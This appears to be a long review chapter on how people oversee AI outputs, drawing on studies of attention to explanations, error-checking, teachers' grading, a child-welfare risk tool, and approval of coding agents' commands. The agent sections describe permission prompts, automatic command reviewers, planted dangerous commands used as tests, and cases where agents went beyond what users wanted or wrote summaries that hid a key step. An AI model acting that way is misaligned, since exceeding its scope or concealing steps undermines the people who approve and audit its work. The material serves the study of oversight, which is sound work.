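### Explanations that people don't read

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found almost by accident that people can pay little attention to explanations. Their participants, recruited online, predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 cases, they made a prediction on their own, saw the AI's prediction, and then gave a final answer. Most participants also saw an explanation of which facts about the student had most influenced the AI's prediction, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text.

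To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the AI's explanations. 87% of the participants who got this test failed it. Across the study, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's answer and explanation in 44.8% of cases.

Spillner and colleagues found little sign that the people who failed the hidden test were clicking through for the money. All of them had passed an ordinary attention test in the final questionnaire. Across the study, people who gave their final answer in under two seconds were right at least as often as people who took longer. The hidden instruction also happened to be in the easiest case of the set, where every participant had already chosen the correct answer and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on.

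Participants generally spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them. Spending less time on agreements makes sense because errors are less likely, but the participant and the AI can still make the same mistake. Participants' first answers were right 65.5% of the time, and the AI was right about 73% of the time. If they made mistakes independently, the AI would be wrong in 41% of disagreements and 16% of agreements.

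Reading explanations didn't reliably help people. Participants took about four times as long with a text explanation as with none. Among people with no experience of AI, those who got the text switched to the AI's answer in 77% of the disagreements where the AI was right and they were wrong, but also in 73% of those where the AI was wrong and they were right. The text listed the facts the AI had relied on, but participants couldn't use that to check whether the student had graduated. A manager therefore can't tell from the time staff spend on explanations whether they are checking the AI's answers.

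### When rejecting an answer means more work

A reviewer who finds an error often has to fix it too, so she gains less by checking. In the sales example with a 10% chance of error, if correcting a figure takes her 30 minutes, finding an error saves only 20 of the 50 minutes. The check then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 minutes, which no longer makes up for the two minutes it takes. If somebody else would lose the 50 minutes, she also has a reason to keep quiet about an error she has already found.

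In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra work of this kind discourages people from correcting an AI. They showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

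The researchers varied three features of the task in a 2 × 2 × 2 design and randomly assigned each person to one of the eight combinations.

| Feature | One half of participants | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a figure | Had to enter the correct one | Only had to flag it |
| The AI's first three figures | All correct | All wrong |
| Bonus | £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | None |

Everyone also received £1.95 for taking part. The results cover only the last seven tables, where four of the AI's figures were wrong and three were right.

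People who had to enter the correct figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures. They missed more errors but overrode fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' age, attitudes and other characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have made their criterion for rejecting a figure stricter.

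If undetected errors cost a company much more than needless overrides, such a rule would do harm even without changing accuracy. The effect in the experiment was weak, but participants only had to enter one number, which is much less work than rewriting a report. It is unclear from the answers whether people searched less carefully or noticed errors and didn't correct them.

Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of people could flag errors and another could correct them. People would then not have to correct the errors they flag, but the second group would have to deal with more false alarms, and an organisation would have to pay for both groups.

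The bonus had no meaningful effect, but this is weak evidence that money doesn't motivate careful checking. An average participant had a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75, an expected gain of only 7.5 pence. Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants may already have been doing their best. Vasconcelos and colleagues did find an effect when they raised the reward for correct answers.

Effort can't help much when people don't know what to look for. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules on what counts as a company's emissions, even though the rules were on the screen. They also rejected one correct figure 79% of the time, because recognising it as correct required understanding two ways to count emissions from electricity. For errors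 like these, paying people more won't make a check much more likely to succeed.

People judged the other seven figures in much the same way whether the first three were all correct or all wrong. This is a problem for the simplest version of the cost-benefit account, since three errors in a row should make a reviewer think checking is worthwhile. Beck and colleagues offer two explanations: people may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI, or they may have judged every figure afresh. Some participants may also have overlooked the early errors and so had no reason to become suspicious.

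Participants' attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of their performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical people were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures than people who liked AI. Beck and colleagues worry that AI researchers, who tend to view AI favourably, may overlook errors when they evaluate AI systems.

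Whether sceptics are better reviewers depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suspicion helped in this experiment because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. Suppose that sceptics catch 10 percentage points more of the wrong outputs and needlessly reject 5 points more of the right ones. They would do better than other reviewers in this experiment. But if an AI got 20 of 1,000 outputs wrong, they would catch two more errors and reject 49 more correct outputs.

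### Finding an error in an agent's work

Beck and colleagues' participants had the whole table in front of them. But an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, may leave its mistake in a file that the reviewer never opens. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that an agent's short summary of its work can hide the step that mattered most. Showing people everything isn't a good solution either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues report three studies of an agent that operates a computer. When people checked its work from a long list of steps with summaries in between, they missed small errors that greatly affected the result.

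A full check of a long task is also expensive. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake. The chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%

Reading each of the 200 steps for 30 seconds would take 100 minutes. If this catches 80% of mistakes, it saves time only when a mistake would waste more than about 11 hours. A five-minute test of the finished result that catches half of the mistakes would save time when a mistake would waste more than 55 minutes. Reviewers of long tasks therefore need to be good at choosing what to test.

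The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows how hard that choice is. Each of the 36 participants completed six tasks. In two of them, the agent's code had a silent defect, which the required automatic checks didn't reveal. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. The table shows how far participants got in the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

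| Stage reached | Number of tasks | Share of all 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 37% |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28, or 39%.

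One task was to write code that calculates how much a club member owes. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal the error, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. To find it, a participant had to try something like a charge followed by an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero.

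Participants made an effort to check, relying on the required test alone in only six of the 71 tasks. But in half of the tasks they never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Many ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to check its own work. When they had the right evidence, they recognised the defect 30 times out of 35. The cost-benefit account explains why people skip checks, but most of these people had made the effort to check and chose a method that had little chance of finding this defect.

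The clean results then reassured participants. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect and gave a rating. In the first three tasks, average confidence was 4.12 when they missed a defect and 4.30 when they fixed one, so a manager who asked people how sure they were would learn almost nothing about whether they had missed a defect.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked would be a little more useful. Participants rated their thoroughness 4.14 on average when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. These ratings were informative mainly when the researchers compared the same person across tasks, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough weren't necessarily more thorough than others.

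Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Anyone who found a defect then had to spend time fixing it, so the difference doesn't show that slowing down helps people find defects.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they understood the results better, and their checks seemed better targeted. Practice and the discovery that the tasks contained traps may each explain some of the improvement. One participant said that an unexpected failure had made them think there were traps.

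Programming skill probably matters too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no apparent difference.

Success varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% average depends on which defects were used and isn't a general catch rate for programmers. One participant said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more when it mattered. Real projects give people more reason to check, but they also contain far more code. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, nearly all the research it draws on about human oversight predates agents that work on long tasks.

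### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents can delete files, send data to other computers and change live systems, so some of them show the user a command and run it only after the user clicks to approve it. Each decision takes only a few seconds, but the user may have to make dozens in an afternoon.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the requests for approval from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Neither figure proves that people are careless, because if 1% of commands are harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%.

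Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than individual commands. That may be true, since a plan comes up less often and affects the whole task. But people can reject a plan because they change their minds or want a different approach, so we can't tell from the rejection rate how many faulty plans they catch.

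To measure how often people catch errors, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. Under the formula, they therefore had little reason to read the requests, and developers might do better on their own machines. Low stakes are less likely to explain the drop over the session, because they were the same throughout, although testers who reached 50 requests may have worked differently from the others. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining its decision to replace most of these requests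 with an automatic check.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example for Codex, OpenAI's agent. The agent takes 10,000 actions, 720 of which would have interrupted a user for permission. An automatic reviewer rejects seven of the 720.

If a person took 20 seconds to read each request, 720 requests would take four hours. Suppose that seven are harmful and careful reading would catch 80% of those. Reading them all would save time overall if a harmful command wastes more than 43 minutes on average, and a deleted database can easily waste more than that. But each request interrupts the work of the person clicking "approve", and about 99% of them are harmless.

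Many people avoid permission requests. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users give Codex full access, and that a sizable minority of users within OpenAI let it run any command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Anthropic found that by June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom.

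Surveys suggest that many developers know they aren't reading everything. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed that they read permission requests carefully, and one interviewee said there was no way to go through them all. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. It recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some entirely, so that people have fewer requests to read and more reason to read them.

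The automatic checks go further and decide nearly all requests themselves. In the test with planted commands, Anthropic's check blocked 89% of them. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. It did less well in an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17%. Anthropic acknowledged that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

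## From seeing an error to overriding it

A reviewer can notice an error and still not correct it. To study the step from noticing an error to overriding it, researchers have to show people the right answer next to the wrong one and see whether they correct the error.

### Teachers who could see the fair mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher read one piece of student work in their own subject, along with a list showing which of its five parts were correct. The work already had a mark of 5 out of 10. For about half the teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI grading system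 had. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

The outcome was the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3 in either version, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0. The table shows the average gaps.

| Mark of 5/10 was | From a colleague | From an AI | Raw difference | Regression estimate |
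|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.117 | −0.108 (not significant) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the gap was 22% larger than for a colleague's mark, which is the regression estimate divided by the average gap for a colleague's mark (0.300/1.384). The raw averages differ by only 14%, though this is within the estimate's 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 36%. The regression adjusts for teachers' subject, county, age, usual leniency and other characteristics. It is a little surprising that this adjustment raised the estimate by half, because random assignment should already have made the groups similar.

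If every teacher had either corrected the mark fully or left it at 5, the raw averages would mean that 46% let a colleague's harsh mark stand and 53% let the AI's stand. The AI label made some difference, but teachers were poor at correcting the mark whoever had given it, even with the evidence on the same page.

The teachers did even worse with lenient marks, where the average gap was nearly 2 points. A teacher who changed nothing would have had a gap of 3. Some of this gap may have nothing to do with the suggested mark, since many teachers may dislike giving anyone 2 out of 10. No group marked the work without first seeing a 5, so the experiment can show what the AI label changed, but not how much the suggestion itself pulled teachers' marks towards it (anchoring).

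The AI label could also have made a difference for lenient marks, although the study found no significant one. The confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41 points, so the label could have widened the gap by as much as it did for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues found a significant difference between harsh and lenient marks when they analysed both together. However, the study's public registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (2024), doesn't mention harsh and lenient marks. It describes 600 teachers in two groups, and its outcome is how close their marks would be to the first grader's. Part of the registration isn't public, so the researchers may have planned the split there.

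Each teacher judged only one piece of work, and the suggested mark was always wrong. The experiment therefore can't separate sensitivity from the criterion, because the teachers who corrected the AI might also have changed marks that were right. The teachers also had no prior experience with this AI, and no real student would receive the mark. The same team has since registered a follow-up trial, *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (2026), in which teachers will answer several surveys that include AI marks of varying strictness.

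The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was statistically significant among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* overstates this result by presenting younger, more educated and more tech-confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two groups barely differ, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of the confidence intervals overlap. The headline is also too broad, since the result held only for harsh marks and the teachers said they trusted the AI less.

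### Did the AI seem more competent?

After giving their mark, teachers rated the original grader's ability, intentions, fairness, responsibility and reasoning from −5 to +5. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings to argue that teachers didn't change a harsh AI's marks because it seemed competent and accountable.

They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between, such as an opinion of the grader:

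indirect effect = (effect of the AI label on the rating) × (effect of the rating on the gap)

For harsh marks, the indirect effect was 0.218 points through perceived ability, about 73% of the total effect, and 0.143 points through responsibility, nearly half of the total. The shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each rating separately, and teachers who gave a high rating on one tended to do so on the others.

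But teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks, which makes the first number in the formula negative. Suppose the AI label lowers the ability rating by one point, and each extra point of perceived ability widens the gap by 0.1. The indirect effect is then −0.1, so teachers should have corrected the AI more than the colleague. The paper reports this pattern for lenient marks, but a positive indirect effect for harsh marks. Because the first number is negative, the second must also be negative for their product to be positive. Teachers who thought better of the grader must therefore have ended up closer to the fair mark, which is the opposite of the explanation.

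The adjustments for teachers' characteristics are unlikely to have reversed the difference in ratings, because assignment was random. Goulas and colleagues point out that the AI's disadvantage in perceived ability was smaller for harsh marks than for lenient ones. This might help explain why the AI's harsh marks fared better than its lenient ones, but it can't explain why they fared better than a colleague's harsh marks.

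Another problem is that teachers rated the grader after deciding on the marks. A teacher who has just let a 5 stand has a reason to call the grader competent, so the decision may have shaped the rating. The researchers chose this order so that the ratings wouldn't influence the marks, and they call the mediation results suggestive. A better test would be to tell teachers about the grader's track record beforehand and see whether that changes how many of its errors they correct.

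Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, described the finding differently in Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, saying, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Her description fits the ratings better than the mediation account does. It also differs from the result of the experiment on emissions figures, where people who were sceptical of AI accepted fewer of its errors.

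The experiment gives decent evidence that the label mattered for harsh marks, but little evidence about why. Teachers may see a colleague's harsh mark as a personal lapse, and an AI's as the result of a strict rule that they may not know. Their ratings of the colleague depended on whether the mark was harsh or lenient, while their ratings of the AI didn't, which is roughly what one would expect if they thought the AI followed fixed rules. But nobody has tested this explanation directly.

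### Does it matter which way the AI is wrong?

Other experiments don't support a general rule that people defer to machines that give harsher judgments. If they did, designers could plan for it. For example, a hospital might ask for a second opinion whenever its software gives the more serious diagnosis.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written statements about events such as operations and car accidents were true. Participants also saw a fictitious AI's verdict on each statement and its level of confidence. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for others. People followed the more accurate AI more closely, but they departed from it more when it was more confident, especially when its verdict was that somebody was lying.

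These participants resisted the harsh judgement, whereas the teachers accepted it. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest unless they have a strong reason for doubt, and that accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences. Marking a student down is a normal part of a teacher's job and carries less stigma. The scale may also explain part of the effect of confidence. If people tend to give moderate answers, they will be further from an extreme prediction than from a cautious one. But that would apply equally to confident verdicts that a statement was true, so it doesn't explain why people resisted accusations more.

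Judges have shown a similar reluctance. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a Maryland study of recommended sentences that people had miscalculated. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high. The study did not involve AI, so this finding is about advice in general.

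One reason may be that an error is easier to object to when it hurts someone. In the experiment on unjust pay decisions, people flagged denied rises more readily than granted ones. The Greek results give this explanation limited support. Teachers corrected harsh marks more fully than lenient ones whether the marks came from an AI or a colleague, but the difference was smaller for the AI (0.23 points, compared with 0.55 for a colleague). If this explanation is right, the AI label weakened teachers' usual readiness to help a student who had been marked down.

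### Overriding the right cases

The mark was always wrong, so the teachers should always have changed it. In real work, the AI is often right, and an override helps only if the reviewer's answer is better than the AI's.

Overriding an AI often makes decisions less accurate. Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier lie-detection experiment in which software alone was right 69% of the time. When people could adjust or overrule it, accuracy fell to about chance. Untrained people can hardly tell lies from truths, so they had nothing useful to add. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) cites a study of bail decisions in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely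 because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement.

A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offers a more encouraging example. Call workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the tool marked the call as a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

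The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the model some wrong inputs, often zeros where a family did have a record, so some scores were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores workers saw and what they did up to December 2017. Their data also included the period before the tool and covered 11,802 calls in total.

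Workers took the tool into account. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after adopting the tool, but afterward it chose more of the high-risk ones. It investigated 71% of calls whose correct score was in the mandatory range, up from 58%.

Yet workers followed the tool less often when it was wrong. They overrode it on 43% of the calls it had marked as mandatory by mistake, compared with 34% of all the calls it marked as mandatory. The 34% includes the mistaken flags, so the rate for correct flags must have been lower. Workers overrode the tool even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so, but the other 57% of mistaken flags still led to an investigation.

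Workers did better when a score was too low. Of the calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in nearly 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. The investigations suggest that they chose well, because social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated calls, compared with 15% of the others in the same range. When a score was too high, workers adjusted for it very little except at the top of the scale.

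This difference makes sense if workers consider it much worse to ignore a child in danger than to investigate a family needlessly. But it could also come from the information they had. An alarming detail in a call can contradict a low score, while a caller who says little doesn't give a worker much reason to reject a high one.

### What the hotline workers knew

The workers had heard the call, which the tool didn't use, and could look up the family in the county's database. The database still held the correct records when the fault fed zeros to the model, so a worker could see a family's previous contact with child services even if the model had scored the family as though there had been none.

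The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who started afterwards would do as well. The tool also gave no explanation for its scores. A list of the model's inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might have led workers to trust the list and stop checking the database.

The workers may not have realised that any particular score was wrong. A worker who hears about a serious disruption to a family's routine and finds a long record may decide to investigate whatever the score is. Her decision would then agree with the correct score because both reflect the same facts. This would still protect the child, but she would not have detected and corrected an error, and her decision would not have alerted the county to the fault.

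Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones. A "correct" score is only what the model would have predicted with the right inputs, so it could still be mistaken about a family. If the errors had come from the model's predictions rather than its inputs, the database would have given workers less of an advantage. The errors weren't assigned at random, so the calls with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that it would be unethical to deliberately show workers wrong scores as an experiment.

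A later study supports the idea that extra information is the deciding factor. Almog cites research by Grimon and Mills on child-protection workers who made better decisions with an algorithm's help. The workers knew that the algorithm had learned only from the family's background, so only they had the details of the call. They were also trained on what they could do better than the algorithm.

### Adjusting every prediction by the same amount

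When an AI's output is a number, a reviewer can adjust it instead of accepting or rejecting it outright, so the size of the adjustment matters. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied how people adjust predictions for inliers, which are ordinary cases that resemble the data the AI learned from, and outliers, which are unusual cases. The AI's predictions for outliers usually need larger corrections because these cases don't resemble that data.

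Suppose an AI forecasts a shop's ice-cream sales. Its forecasts are about 2 boxes too low on ordinary days and 20 boxes too low on days hotter than any in its data. A manager who knows that the forecasts tend to be low might add 11 boxes every day. Her corrected forecasts would still be 9 boxes too low on the hottest days, and on ordinary days they would be about 9 boxes too high, which is worse than the AI's original error.

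In the first experiment, people who saw a mixture of ordinary and unusual cases made adjustments that were too similar. Their final predictions were about 2.4 to 2.8 times as far from the best possible ones as those of people who saw only one kind of case. People could evidently find a reasonable adjustment when every case called for about the same one, but they had difficulty changing it from case to case.

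In the second experiment, the researchers added a message to some cases, either a warning that the case lay outside the AI's usual data or an endorsement saying it lay within.

| Message | Reduction in distance from the best prediction |
|---|---|
| Warnings on unusual cases | 35% |
| Endorsements on ordinary cases | 28% |
| Both | 49% |

Using both messages roughly halved people's distance from the best prediction. If the people in this experiment started out as far off as those in the first, they would still have been about 1.2 to 1.4 times as far off as people who saw only one kind of case. In a third experiment, the messages also helped when some cases lay only slightly outside the AI's data.

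Unlike a general reminder that AI makes mistakes, these warnings identify the cases that need a larger change. Software can produce them without having the right answer, just by comparing the new case with the AI's training data. The endorsements are useful because they discourage people from changing predictions that are already good.

Ordinary cases can still be hard, though. The software may not recognize a thin bleed in an adult's head scan as an outlier, and an endorsement could make a radiologist less willing to correct the result. The messages would suit an AI that fails mainly on unfamiliar inputs, so before using the messages, a hospital would have to find out whether its tool fails that way.

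### Overriding for the sake of appearance

People can also override an AI because of how accepting its help looks to others. Almog tested this with 220 people in the United States, who sorted 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle". They gave an answer, saw an AI's answer, and could then switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. Their own first answers were right about 47% of the time.

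At the end, all participants had to join a video call of a minute or two to find out whether they had won a $5 bonus. The bonus depended only on whether their final answer for one randomly chosen picture was correct. Half the participants also learned that, during the call, a researcher would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

| | Ordinary call | Call that reviewed AI use |
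|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all pictures | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed with them | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| Final answer correct | 80.9% | 78.2% |

People who expected the review switched less often and made more mistakes. Their first answers were as good as the other group's, and they took about as long to decide, so a change in effort probably doesn't explain the result. They also seem to have known that something was holding them back. Only 38 of the 110 strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI, compared with 55 in the other group, and more of them felt uncomfortable about the call (42 compared with 27).

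Almog estimates how good the answers were that people kept in place of the AI's. If x is the share of those answers that were correct, then

4.5 × 0.85 − 2.7 = 4.5 × x

This gives x = 25%. But that figure assumes the AI was right 85% of the time when people disagreed with it, and an AI is usually less accurate on disagreements than overall. Out of every 100 pictures, participants and the AI agreed on about 45 and disagreed on about 55. Even if all 45 shared answers were correct, the AI must have been right on at least 40 of the 55 disagreements, or 73%, to reach 85% overall. Using 73% in the formula lowers x to about 13%. Both values of x are rough because the measured effects are uncertain, but anywhere in that range, people were replacing good advice with answers that were usually wrong.

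Doing so cost participants little. Each wrong final answer cost 10 cents on average ($5/50), and the drop in accuracy cost about 14 cents over the whole session. Some may have been willing to lose that much to avoid looking dependent on a machine in front of a stranger. When a doctor does the same thing to impress a colleague, the patient bears the consequences.

People can also feel pressure to follow an AI. Almog mentions that someone who rarely follows one may seem unwilling to adapt to new technology, and cites evidence that an algorithm's recommendation can protect a judge's reputation when a decision turns out badly. An organisation that monitors how often its staff agree with the AI may therefore cause them to agree more or less often. It would do better to tell staff that it will judge them on whether their final decisions were right, not on how often they agreed with the AI.

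### What people could see, and who paid for mistakes

The four studies differ in what people knew when they decided, and in who would have suffered from a wrong decision.

| Study | What people could see | Who bore the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Greek teachers | A list that showed the fair mark | A fictional student |
| Hotline workers | The call and the county's records | Real children and families |
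| Ordinary and unusual cases | The AI's prediction, sometimes with a warning or endorsement | Nobody outside the experiment |
| Blurred pictures | A poor image, their own first answer and the AI's | The participants, at 10 cents per wrong answer |

Good information seems necessary for good overrides, but people don't override in proportion to how much of it they have. The teachers had all the information they needed to find the fair mark, but on average they removed only about half of the error in the AI's harsh marks. People looking at blurred pictures had very little information, but they kept their own answer in more than a fifth of disagreements with the AI, even when nobody was reviewing their use of it. The hotline workers had messier evidence than the teachers, but it came from outside the tool, and they overrode the tool more often when it was wrong.

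Higher stakes didn't consistently go with better overriding either. The hotline workers' decisions mattered most, and they overrode fairly well. But the participants with the blurred pictures were the only ones who certainly faced consequences for their own mistakes, and they made more of them just to look better on a short call. We can't isolate the effect of stakes by comparing these studies, because the people, tasks and tools were all different. Researchers could test it by giving the same teachers the same harsh marks and telling only some of them that a real student would receive the result.

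People don't always override errors, even when doing so is easy. The teachers only had to type a different number, whereas the hotline workers sometimes had to persuade a supervisor and still rejected more than four in ten of the mistaken flags.

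## How a noticed error changes later decisions

When a radiologist corrects her AI tool's result on one scan, the mistake is evidence about the tool, so it makes sense for her to be somewhat more suspicious of its results on the remaining scans. How much more suspicious depends on what she already knew about the tool.

### How much one error should count

Suppose she starts with no idea how accurate the tool is, and considers every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely. By Bayes' rule, after s right outputs and f wrong ones, the chance that the next output is right is

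(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

| Right outputs before the error | Estimated accuracy before the error | Estimated accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 75% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 98.1% |

One error lowers her estimate of the AI's accuracy by 11 percentage points after 5 right outputs, but by only 1 point after 100. In both cases, it doubles her estimated odds that the next output is wrong, from 1:6 to 2:6 or from 1:101 to 2:101. For someone whose job is to find errors, the change in odds matters more than the change in percentage points. In the signal detection formulas, doubling the odds lowers the best criterion (c) by ln 2 divided by d′, or about 0.35 for a reviewer with a d′ of 2.

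An error should change a user's mind about an AI tool much less if she already has better information about its accuracy. If she knows that the tool got 20 of 1,000 test scans wrong, one more error raises its error rate only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

She also has to decide which earlier outputs to count. Suppose 95 of the 100 correct outputs were for adults and 5 were for babies, and the error is on a baby's scan. If she counts the two groups separately, her estimate falls to 75% for babies and stays at 99% for adults. She should then check babies' scans much more carefully and adults' scans as before.

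Few people keep tallies like this, so a conspicuous error can easily influence them more than it should. A missed bleed that nearly killed a patient is easier to remember than a hundred correct results that look much alike. The harm is a good reason to check similar cases carefully, but it isn't evidence that the tool makes mistakes often.

Errors that a user doesn't notice lead her to underestimate the tool's error rate. If she catches only half of the errors, the true rate is about twice the rate she sees. A tool that makes one obvious mistake can therefore seem worse than a tool that makes ten that are hard to notice.

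### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

Researchers already knew that people often prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, showed that seeing the algorithm make mistakes strengthens this preference. In their example, drivers who take a detour and arrive late usually think little of it if the detour was their own idea, but many would hesitate to use a GPS again if they had been following its directions.

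In the first of their five experiments, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well real past students had done. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group began by watching a statistical model make 15 predictions, one made 15 predictions of its own, one did both, and one did neither. People in the first three groups saw the true result after each prediction. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten more students would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

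Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on themselves. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform them. People who had seen their own mistakes were not significantly less likely to choose themselves. Seeing the model's predictions also made people less likely to choose it when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers, where their error was nearly twice the model's, and when they chose between the model and another participant.

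Some of the lost confidence was justified. After the first experiment, participants estimated how often each set of predictions came within five percentiles of the truth, and we can compare their estimates with the actual rates using the bonuses.

| | The model | The participants |
|---|---|---|
| Guess by people who had seen neither | 47% | 37% |
| Guess by people who had seen both | 37% | 32% |
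| Actual rate | 18% | 14% |

Seeing the model's predictions gave people a more realistic view of it. But they needed to know whether it predicted better than they did, and the group that had seen both its predictions and their own still thought it did. Across the five experiments, most people who had seen the model err still bet on the human. Even those who said they were equally confident in both usually bet on the human.

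These participants had to accept or reject the model for a whole series of predictions, whereas a reviewer can decide about each output separately. That difference seems to matter, since a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its predictions even slightly.

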